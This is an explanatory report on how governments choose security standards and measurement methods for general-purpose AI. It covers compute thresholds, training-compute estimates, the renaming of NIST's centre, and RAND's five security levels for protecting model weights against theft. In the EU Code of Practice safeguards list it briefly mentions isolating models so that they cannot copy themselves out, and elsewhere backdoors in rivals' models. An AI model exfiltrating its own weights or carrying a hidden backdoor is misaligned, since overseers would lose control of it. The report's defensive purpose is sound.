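# Security standards and measurement frameworks for general-purpose AI: how governments choose, apply and align them

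## What standards and measurements do, and why governments now give them priority

General-purpose AI means AI models that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Developers train these models on broad data, mostly text, images and computer code. The same model may then draft letters, write software, answer medical questions or operate a computer for its user. The best known are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Models at or near the highest capability available at a given time are called frontier models.

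Governments that want to oversee general-purpose AI models need agreed standards and measurement methods. Standards set out how well developers must protect a model and the systems around it. Measurement methods set out how to test what a model can do and how confident the tester can be in the result. Both are hard to write because the models have such a broad range of uses. A developer has no full list of those uses and learns much of what a model can do only by testing it after training.

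### Law, standard and measurement

A law sets a duty, and a standard sets out how to meet it. A standard is a published, agreed specification of requirements or methods, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. A measurement shows whether someone has met the duty. For example, an electric kettle sold in the European Union involves all three.

Under the EU's Low Voltage Directive of 2014, a manufacturer may sell electrical equipment only if it does not endanger people, domestic animals or property. Legislators did not specify how much current may leak into a kettle's metal body. Engineers agreed on that limit in EN 60335-1, the European safety standard for household appliances, which allows 0.75 milliamperes for a portable appliance with an earth connection. To test a kettle, a technician runs it at 1.15 times its rated power and connects a small circuit, which imitates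 the electrical resistance of a human body, between the metal and the supply. If the meter reads 0.4 milliamperes, the kettle passes. A manufacturer whose kettle passes every test in the standard can presume that it has met the directive. A manufacturer with an unusual design may choose not to follow the standard, but must then prove with other evidence that the kettle is safe.

When kettles change, engineers can revise the safety standard without anyone having to amend the law. This works only if the standard measures something known to relate to harm. The limit for leakage current does, because researchers know roughly what current a person can feel and what current stops the heart. Nobody has a comparable figure for general-purpose AI. A tester might report that a model completed 60 per cent of a set of hacking exercises, but no agreed scale connects that percentage with the damage a criminal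 could do with the model. A government can therefore copy the structure of product safety law into AI policy fairly quickly and still lack the measurements that the structure depends on.

### Four kinds of standard

A management-system standard covers how an organisation is run. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. A company that follows it assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses them at planned intervals, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An auditor can certify the company without anyone testing a model, so a certified company can still produce dangerous models.

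Technical control standards list specific safeguards, which security specialists call controls. ETSI TS 104 223, a European specification from 2025, calls for developers and operators of AI systems to use safeguards such as limits on who can access a model and its training data. An inspector can check whether a safeguard is in place, but not always whether it would stop a capable attacker.

A test-method standard specifies the equipment, conditions and calculation for a measurement. IEC 60990, for example, specifies the circuit that imitates the human body in electrical safety tests. In AI, ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, covers how to measure the performance of classifiers, which are systems that sort inputs into categories. Measuring a classifier's performance is much easier than measuring what a general-purpose model can do.

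Finally, reporting formats specify what a test report contains, so that readers can compare reports. Laboratories that test kettles in different countries fill in the same form. AI developers have the model card, a short document describing a model's uses, tests and limits, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. But developers mostly decide for themselves what to include in their model cards.

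Committees find management system standards the easiest of these to agree on, because they can write one without deciding what makes a model dangerous. An official who asks a supplier for "certification to an AI standard" is therefore likely to receive a management system certificate, the kind that has least to do with the model.

### The bodies that write standards and run tests

Most international standards in this field come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission. Both work through national members, and they run a joint committee on AI, whose standards carry the prefix ISO/IEC. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, also have a joint committee, which drafts the standards that the European Commission has requested to support the EU AI Act. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is the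 third officially recognised European standards body. Companies can join it directly, and its AI work has concentrated on cybersecurity.

These organisations write documents and do not test models. Public testing of frontier models falls mainly to government institutes.

In the United States, the responsible agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST (2026) describes itself as the nation's lead agency for measurement science and standards; it is not a regulator. It houses a centre that evaluates advanced AI models, which the Biden administration created as the US AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reported him as saying that "censorship and regulations" had long been used under the guise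 of national security, and that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. Carvao (2025) saw a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation and found the language somewhat contradictory, since the centre was to uphold national security standards without limiting anyone by them.

The third name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This is the same body, as its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists CAISI's assessments under the new name. The page gives no date for the change, but it most likely happened around 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", announced that day in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*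 (2017), was last modified on 30 September. News reports fit this timing: TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), a Taiwanese report of 21 July, uses CAISI, while Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), of 12 October, uses CAISSI.

The new vocabulary does not change what the centre covers. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever the existing statute defines as artificial intelligence, and that it applies only to non-statutory documents. An American text on "SI standards" is therefore about AI standards, not specifically about machines that surpass human ability, which is what the industry usually means by superintelligence. Most of the centre's agreements and test reports so far predate the change and carry the name CAISI.

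Its leadership has been unsteady too. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the administration pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days in spring 2026 and appointed Chris Fall. TechNews reported that Fall resigned after about three months. In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This turnover probably matters more than the name, because the centre's results are useful only if it measures the same way from one year to the next. Industry may also get its own standards body. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes a White House plan, alongside an accord with six frontier developers, under which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may permit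 industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it mainly evaluates general-purpose large language models, especially those most likely to be used in high-stakes settings. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over models and relies on their goodwill. By contrast, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and can demand information from them.

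Ten governments compare their methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China and India are not members. The group started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the new name as reflecting the members' priorities. The new name replaces "safety" with "measurement"; the American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The members met again in Seoul in 2026 to continue work on best practice in evaluation, according to a July post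 by the AI Security Institute.

### Two meanings of security

The British institute replaced "safety" in its name with "security", which has two meanings here. It can mean protecting the model from theft and tampering, such as an intruder copying the weights or adding corrupted examples to the training data. It can also mean protecting people from harm the model could help someone cause, such as by breaking into a power company's network or making a nerve agent.

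The duties that NIST lists for its centre cover both meanings. The centre is to develop guidelines to "measure and improve the security of SI systems". It is also to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Another duty, looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems, involves both meanings, because the worry is that the maker has tampered with the model to harm its users.

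A model can need one kind of security standard without the other. Open-weight models are one example, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026. A standard against theft of the weights is irrelevant to that model, but CAISI still had reason to assess it. Conversely, a hospital must guard its model against tampering even if the model has no dangerous abilities, because doctors act on its output. For closed frontier models the two kinds are connected, because the more harm a model could do in the wrong hands, the more serious a theft would be. A promise of "AI security standards" could refer to either kind, so an official should ask which before signing up to it.

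### The reasons governments give

The United States first argued for AI standards as a way to speed up adoption. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), issued by the White House on 23 July 2025 and archived by AGORA, aims first to remove regulation. It treats slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. It attributes slow adoption partly to distrust, a complex regulatory landscape and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". Its proposed remedies include NIST-led efforts in sectors such as healthcare, energy and agriculture to develop national standards and measure how much AI raises productivity in realistic tasks.

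A separate part of the plan covers what the White House called an "AI evaluations ecosystem". NIST was to publish guidelines for federal agencies to run their own evaluations, and to lead work with other agencies on the science of measurement. CAISI was to convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation were to invest in testbeds, where new systems could be tried in secure, real-world settings. A consortium under NIST was to develop techniques and metrics that different organisations could share. Over time, regulators were to explore using evaluations when applying existing law to AI.

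The plan also shows that politics can shape the content of a standard. The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It also told CAISI to study whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points.

By May 2026, security had become the main priority. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before release, and renegotiated its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. Fall, still director at the time, justified the agreements by saying that "independent, rigorous measurement science" is needed to understand frontier AI and its implications for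 national security.

British ministers have used both arguments. In December 2025 the UK government said that public trust was vital to AI adoption, and that adoption would lead to new jobs and growing businesses. In his first speech to the UN General Assembly, on 22 September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to make AI central to the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, with the aim of "agreeing a single set of global principles and standards", and to introduce new laws if the British people needed protecting, according to *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026). He argued partly on democratic grounds, and is quoted by Stan (2026) in *'Rise to this moment'* as saying that decisions on this technology are "too important to be left to chance" and belong with elected governments.

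Burnham also said the standards have a practical purpose, which is to secure the transparency and access that governments need to strengthen their preparedness and keep development safe, according to B.T.'s Danish report *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). Access is especially significant because the UK institute cannot compel developers to provide it, and an international standard that obliged them to open their models to testers would give the UK government that access.

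The third motive is trade, which NIST states openly. The centre is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a company whose own practice becomes the international standard can sell in many countries without changing its product, while its competitors have to adapt theirs. Commercial interest does not make a standard bad, and appliance manufacturers have always sat on the committees that write the rules for kettles. But a body that promotes one country's industry and also publishes assessments of competitors' models will have to show its methods in more detail than a neutral laboratory would if it wants other governments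 to rely on the results.

It is uncertain how far the British and American aims fit together. In Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian report of the speech, the prime minister offers Britain as an "honest broker" with ties to Washington, Brussels and Beijing. Stan notes that hours earlier Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI. Voluntary technical standards need not amount to such a scheme, and the United States was among the Network's ten members when the UK listed them in December 2025. Still, dominance of international standards and agreement on a single set through the G20 are different goals. Since the speech, the UK has secured something smaller, an agreement with Canada on 13 October 2026 to work on interoperable AI security standards, which can differ in wording and still allow each country to recognise the other's practices.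 On common international standards, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two governments only to identifying priority areas for future cooperation.

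## Deciding which models the rules cover

A government that adopts a standard for general-purpose AI must also decide which models and developers have to follow it. Developers have released thousands of models, most of them small, and a regulator that tried to supervise them all would have little time for the few that could do serious harm. Legislators can identify those few in five ways: by the computation used in training, the developer's revenue, the model's measured capability, its number of users, or an authority's decision to name a particular model. The main laws combine at least two of these.

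### Thresholds in force

Training compute is the most common measure in law, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* notes. Its unit is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers.

The EU has two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this threshold. The second threshold is 10^25 operations. The AI Act presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, which brings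 extra duties. The 2026 amendments to the Act left that figure unchanged, as shown in the consolidated text of 27 July on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the law's duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and a committee analysis by the California State Assembly lists the increase among the changes made to address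 opposition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two figures, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Legislators first defined a large developer by its spending on compute, then amended the act to use California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. *The Frontier Act*, a US House of Representatives bill from July 2026, also uses 10^26. South Korea's AI Framework Act leaves the number to an enforcement decree. The science ministry's draft of that decree, published for comment in November 2025, set it at 10^26.

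Elsewhere, numerical thresholds are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined nineteen countries without a frontier developer, plus the EU. Seventeen of the twenty define general-purpose AI or something close to it. Fifteen of those use a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical trigger and a power to designate models, and South Korea also considers how a model is used. The study classifies compute thresholds as "capability-based" scoping, so the two jurisdictions it counts in that category do not necessarily test what models can do. It has no category for revenue or user numbers.

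A written description is easy to agree on, but it can be too broad. The phrase "AI that generates content", for example, covers a hobbyist's image generator as well as a frontier model. A middle power that copied California's threshold of 10^26 operations would have a rule that is too narrow. By outside estimates, even the models from Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fall below that threshold, so the rule would reach only foreign companies.

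### Estimating training compute

For a large language model of the usual design, a simple formula gives the training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

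For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold and below California's. This assumes a dense model, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many recent models instead send each token through only a small part of the network, so only the active parameters count. With 40 billion active parameters and the same data, the result is 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds, even if the model has several hundred billion parameters in total.

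Two real models come very close to these figures. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10^24. In DeepSeek's own comparison, V3 scored higher than the Llama model on most benchmarks. The EU presumption therefore covers only the lower-scoring model. The same paper cites Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, which would put both below California's threshold.

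A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed come to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At that rate, reaching 10^25 takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks. Developers already keep these records, so the estimate takes little extra work. A regulator can ask for both calculations and check whether they agree.

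Another advantage of compute is that companies can estimate it early, because they reserve chips months ahead. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold. It accepts an error of 30 per cent either way, so if the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

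Deciding which computation to count is harder. The Commission counts computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discarded, but not computation used for safety testing or failed experiments. Companies that modify someone else's model normally become responsible as providers only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Few will reach that threshold, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the first training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

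### Revenue, users, capability and designation

Revenue is even easier to check than compute, because company accounts already report it and last year's figure is available before training begins. The main argument for a revenue test is that it spares universities and small companies. But revenue only indicates whether a company can afford to comply, and doesn't measure anything about the model. A new laboratory with billions from investors but no customers would escape most of California's duties, however capable its model. Used alone, the test would also cover supermarket chains that trained a chatbot, so California and New York apply it only to developers already over the compute threshold.

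The number of users matters because a fault in a widely used model affects many people at once. Annex XIII of the AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. This presumption is one factor in a decision to designate a model and does not trigger duties by itself. A provider can get the number from its customer database, but only after release. For open-weight models nobody has a reliable count, because people can copy the files and run them without registering. A user count is also a poor guide to the risk of misuse, because a model that helps make a pathogen is dangerous even with one user.

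Measured capability comes closest to what governments worry about. EU law is based on it, defining "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, while the compute figure only creates a presumption that a model has them. The United States has gone further and uses a classified benchmark to designate "covered frontier models". But testing is expensive. It requires specialists in fields such as hacking and virology, a lot of computing time and the developer's cooperation, and the results are uncertain. Testing also has to wait until the model exists, although developers can forecast benchmark scores from smaller training runs and the Commission accepts such forecasts as evidence. A capability rule misses any model whose testers failed to bring out what it can do, and wrongly includes any that does well on the exercises but not in real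 conditions.

Designation lets an authority cover models that a formula would miss. The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and its answers on AI agents list autonomy and tool use as factors that can decide whether a model is designated. The provider can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation. Each designation needs an investigation and a reasoned decision that can survive a court challenge, so an authority can manage only a few a year, usually after the model is on the market, and it will miss models it has not heard of. Rivals and foreign governments may also suspect that it chooses its targets for political reasons, especially if most of them are foreign.

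### Why compute and capability drift apart

Training compute became a legal measure because models trained with more of it generally do better on tests. Several developments have loosened that link.

Researchers keep finding better algorithms and cleaner data, so each year it takes less computation to train a model with a given level of ability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes just over 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in about three and a half years by one trained with less than 10^25. The newer model would fall below the EU's threshold, even though the equally capable older one was above California's.

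In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost, and the Commission's guidelines do not count the compute used to train the large one. New York's original bill addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators later replaced that article of the legislation with one closer to California's.

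Reinforcement learning after the first training run can greatly improve a model's mathematics and coding with much less computation than the first run. The developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, such as programming tasks, and adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that succeed. EU and Californian rules count these operations but give them the same weight as any others in the total. An estimate made before training will also be too low if the developer later decides to do more reinforcement learning than planned.

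The last development is the use of more compute when a model runs, which involves no training. A model can write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, or make a thousand attempts at a problem and keep the best. A thousand attempts use a thousand times as much compute as one and may solve a problem that a single attempt would not, but the training compute figure stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold regimes and found none that imposes obligations based on compute used at run time. Such a rule would be hard to write because the customer often decides how much compute to use, long after the developer has reported its training figure.

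All this lets capable models fall below the threshold. Ordinary models will also increasingly exceed it as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models over 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change it by delegated act, without a new law. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

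Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude many unremarkable models from the EU's rules, but it would also leave a model like DeepSeek-V3 a factor of thirty below the threshold instead of three. No single threshold can correct both errors, because one calls for a higher number and the other for a lower one.

### Compute first, capability second

Critics conclude that governments should not fix compute thresholds in law. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Supporters usually reply, as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler did in 2024, that compute should serve only as a first filter to find the models that deserve a closer look. The European Commission similarly calls compute an imperfect proxy and uses it because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

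The reply is right that it makes sense to calculate compute for every large model and run capability tests on only a few, since the calculation takes an afternoon and proper tests take weeks. But a filter is only useful if the models it exempts from testing are harmless. *The Closing Window* (2026) explicitly states that training thresholds work only under this condition, and DeepSeek-V3 suggests that a filter based on compute alone will not meet it for long.

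A two-stage rule would therefore need to cover some models below its compute threshold. In the first stage, any developer planning to pass a fairly low threshold, say 10^25 FLOP, would notify the regulator before training and agree to make the model available for testing. Developers of smaller models would also have to notify the regulator and allow testing if the model was distilled from a covered one or if its public benchmark scores matched those of the weakest covered model. Epoch AI already uses a similar benchmark comparison to find models that may have passed 10^25 FLOP but whose developers don't publish the figure. The comparison requires few resources, although developers could avoid it by not publishing scores.

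In the second stage, tests of dangerous capabilities would decide which duties apply. A model that showed no serious ability in hacking or weapons development would leave the regime, with only the test result kept on record. The regulator would test it again after substantial further training, or when new tools or a larger run-time budget made it noticeably more capable.

EU law already includes part of this two-stage approach. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations may present benchmark results to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof, cannot rely on safeguards to make its case, and must keep meeting its duties while the Commission decides. The law judges capabilities against the most advanced models at the time, so a model that can help someone break into a power grid could leave the systemic-risk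 class because newer models do it better. A two-stage rule would work better if it set a fixed threshold for dangerous capabilities and applied it to every model.

By the time testers report, the weights have existed for weeks or months, and a thief who copied them in that time would have the model whatever the tests showed. Duties to protect the weights therefore have to start at the first stage, based on the compute estimate alone.

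## Setting the level of protection for model weights

Rules that require developers to protect their model weights must state how much protection is enough. The usual method is to name the strongest attacker a developer must be able to stop, then work out which safeguards that requires. This method comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) that also introduced the field's scale of five security levels.

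### Why weights come first

RAND put the weights ahead of developers' other secrets, such as training data, source code and research methods, partly because the weights contain the results of everything that went into training. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. They need only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights may reveal.

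Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this once the model is running on a thief's hardware, and the thief can retrain the model to stop it refusing. The company can't undo the theft by recovering the file, because the thief can easily make more copies. Citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, by 2024 of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

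The other reason is that weights are easier to protect than architectures or training data. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so they are hard to move out unnoticed, and most employees can use the model without being able to copy the file. By contrast, an engineer can remember an architecture, and much training data comes from public websites.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. It then defined five classes of attacker by the resources they can put into a single operation, and a security level (SL) for each class. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same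 five classes.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
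| SL4 | Leading state agencies in standard operations | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders have much less money and expertise than crime syndicates, but they already have access. RAND put the two in one class because defending against each takes a similar investment. The budgets understate what states can do, since a state agency has usually paid for its tools and infrastructure before the operation starts.

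RAND asked the experts to rate how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. It then assigned each safeguard to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack that safeguard prevents. Eight of the 38 attacks were infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered these attacks.

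Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor authentication, regular software updates and a reputable cloud provider. At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers, logs all sensitive interactions with the weights and has outsiders review its security. SL2 does not cover the insider threat, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

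SL3 assumes that the attacker may already be inside. The developer reduces the number of people who can access the weights, and those who still have access must use software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. An elite external team, with access to designs and code, tries to break in. The developer must also have two independent layers of security, so that defeating one is not enough to reach the weights.

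SL4 requires four such layers, and software alone is no longer enough. One of its main measures is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from the rest of the machine and from the machine's administrators. Another is a hardware limit on how much data can leave the system that holds the weights.

That limit gives the developer more time to notice that a file is being copied. A 2-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, but about six months at 1 megabit per second. The slower connection can still carry about 30,000 tokens of text per second, enough for several hundred researchers to use the model at once. But a public service that generated a trillion tokens a day would send out about 4 terabytes daily, twice the size of the file, so the limit is much less useful for a model with many customers. Some of RAND's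 experts called the measure extremely useful, while others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

At SL5, weights not in use for customers stay on a network with no outside connection. Everyone who enters the room where they are kept is supervised. The weights have eight independent layers of security, and their protection matches what the US government requires for Top Secret material.

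RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Confidential computing, which SL4 relies on, was also not ready for production use. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed about fundamentals on the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper half of the scale therefore rests on expert judgement, with little public evidence behind it. The definition of SL5 is also weaker. It describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart its attackers, while the first four levels describe one that "can likely thwart" them.

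### Turning the scale into standards

RAND did not intend its lists of measures as a complete standard or a compliance regime. An inspector could not use them to pass or fail a company, because many entries are as general as "increased guarding". Several groups are now writing something more precise.

The most detailed public draft covers the highest level, SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, includes security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. In March 2026 it published a preliminary version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is an overlay on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what SL5 adds or changes. The online version (SL5 Task Force, 2026) has 43 controls in ten families.

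The draft divides a developer's systems into two zones. Research takes place on a network with no connection to the outside world. This network contains smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where computers may handle the protected weights directly. The enclaves run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and they have a physical limit on outgoing data. Each enclave must fit within one building. Staff who need to move more data than the limit allows must carry it on encrypted drives.

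Buildings follow parts of the US rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle secrets, including the rules on shielding against signals that leak from equipment. Staff fall into five grades of vetting and monitoring, and even those in the top grade may not enter the most sensitive areas alone.

Some of the necessary hardware does not exist yet. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the host computer's main processor, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to enforce it independently. Commercial chip makers also do not design against physical attacks. New chip features take years to develop, so the draft concentrates on what developers must order or build early. The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, with a prepared developer able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

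American agencies are at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published on 27 July and open for comment until 25 September, analyses threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, building on earlier work on supercomputers. According to the legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft carries out the AI Action Plan's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, but its recommendations are basic. The agenda of a NIST workshop in July (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and on a data centre security framework from CAISI. An SL3 standard would probably be useful sooner than one for SL5, because more companies need SL3 and can reach it.

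RAND has extended the scale to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models cheaper to train or more capable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal these, many as simple as a conversation at a conference. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to make much use of an insight, but with them can use it in every later model. RAND now calls the original levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 and the new levels for insights ISL1 to ISL5. A developer might reasonably choose WSL4 and ISL2, so a contract or regulation that specifies only "level 4" is now ambiguous.

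### What developers must do and what they have promised

In the EU, the main text is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for providers to comply with the AI Act. Measure 6.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each signatory to define a Security Goal that names the attackers its safeguards should stop. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The signatory must consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

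The measure does not name state attackers. A company could therefore set a goal equivalent to SL3 and argue that it does not expect an attack by a state. The Commission could reply that a more capable model makes such an attack more likely, but it would have to argue this separately for each company.

Appendix 4 lists the safeguards. Signatories must:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores weights;
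- encrypt weights in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security;
- check at least every six months which people and programs have access;
- run background checks on staff who could obtain access;
- isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out, and check training data for signs of tampering;
- test their defences through frequent simulated attacks.

A company may replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change to the AI Office. The company must also report how far its measures align with relevant standards or guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report as an example.

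Appendix 4 comes closest to SL3. It includes SL3's restricted interfaces and attention to insiders, but not its two independent layers. It also includes integrity tests for staff and confidential computing from SL4, though signatories need to use confidential computing only "as appropriate". A company that did everything in the appendix would be well protected against criminals but poorly against a determined intelligence agency.

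Twelve companies had made their own commitments in published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a US research group that evaluates AI models. All but one of the twelve policies, that of the South Korean company Naver, cover weight security. Eight set conditions for halting development, which matters if a model needs more protection than its developer can provide.

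OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the EU Code and California's law, describes encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by several people for access to weights. OpenAI also says its security programme aligns with ISO 27001 and related standards and undergoes regular SOC 2 audits, which examine whether a company's controls work over a period of time. These assurances are useful, but neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 specifies an attacker, so they do not show whether a company could withstand ten criminals or a hundred intelligence officers. An official should therefore ask for the Security Goal as well.

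### Choosing a level for a model that helps with cyberattacks

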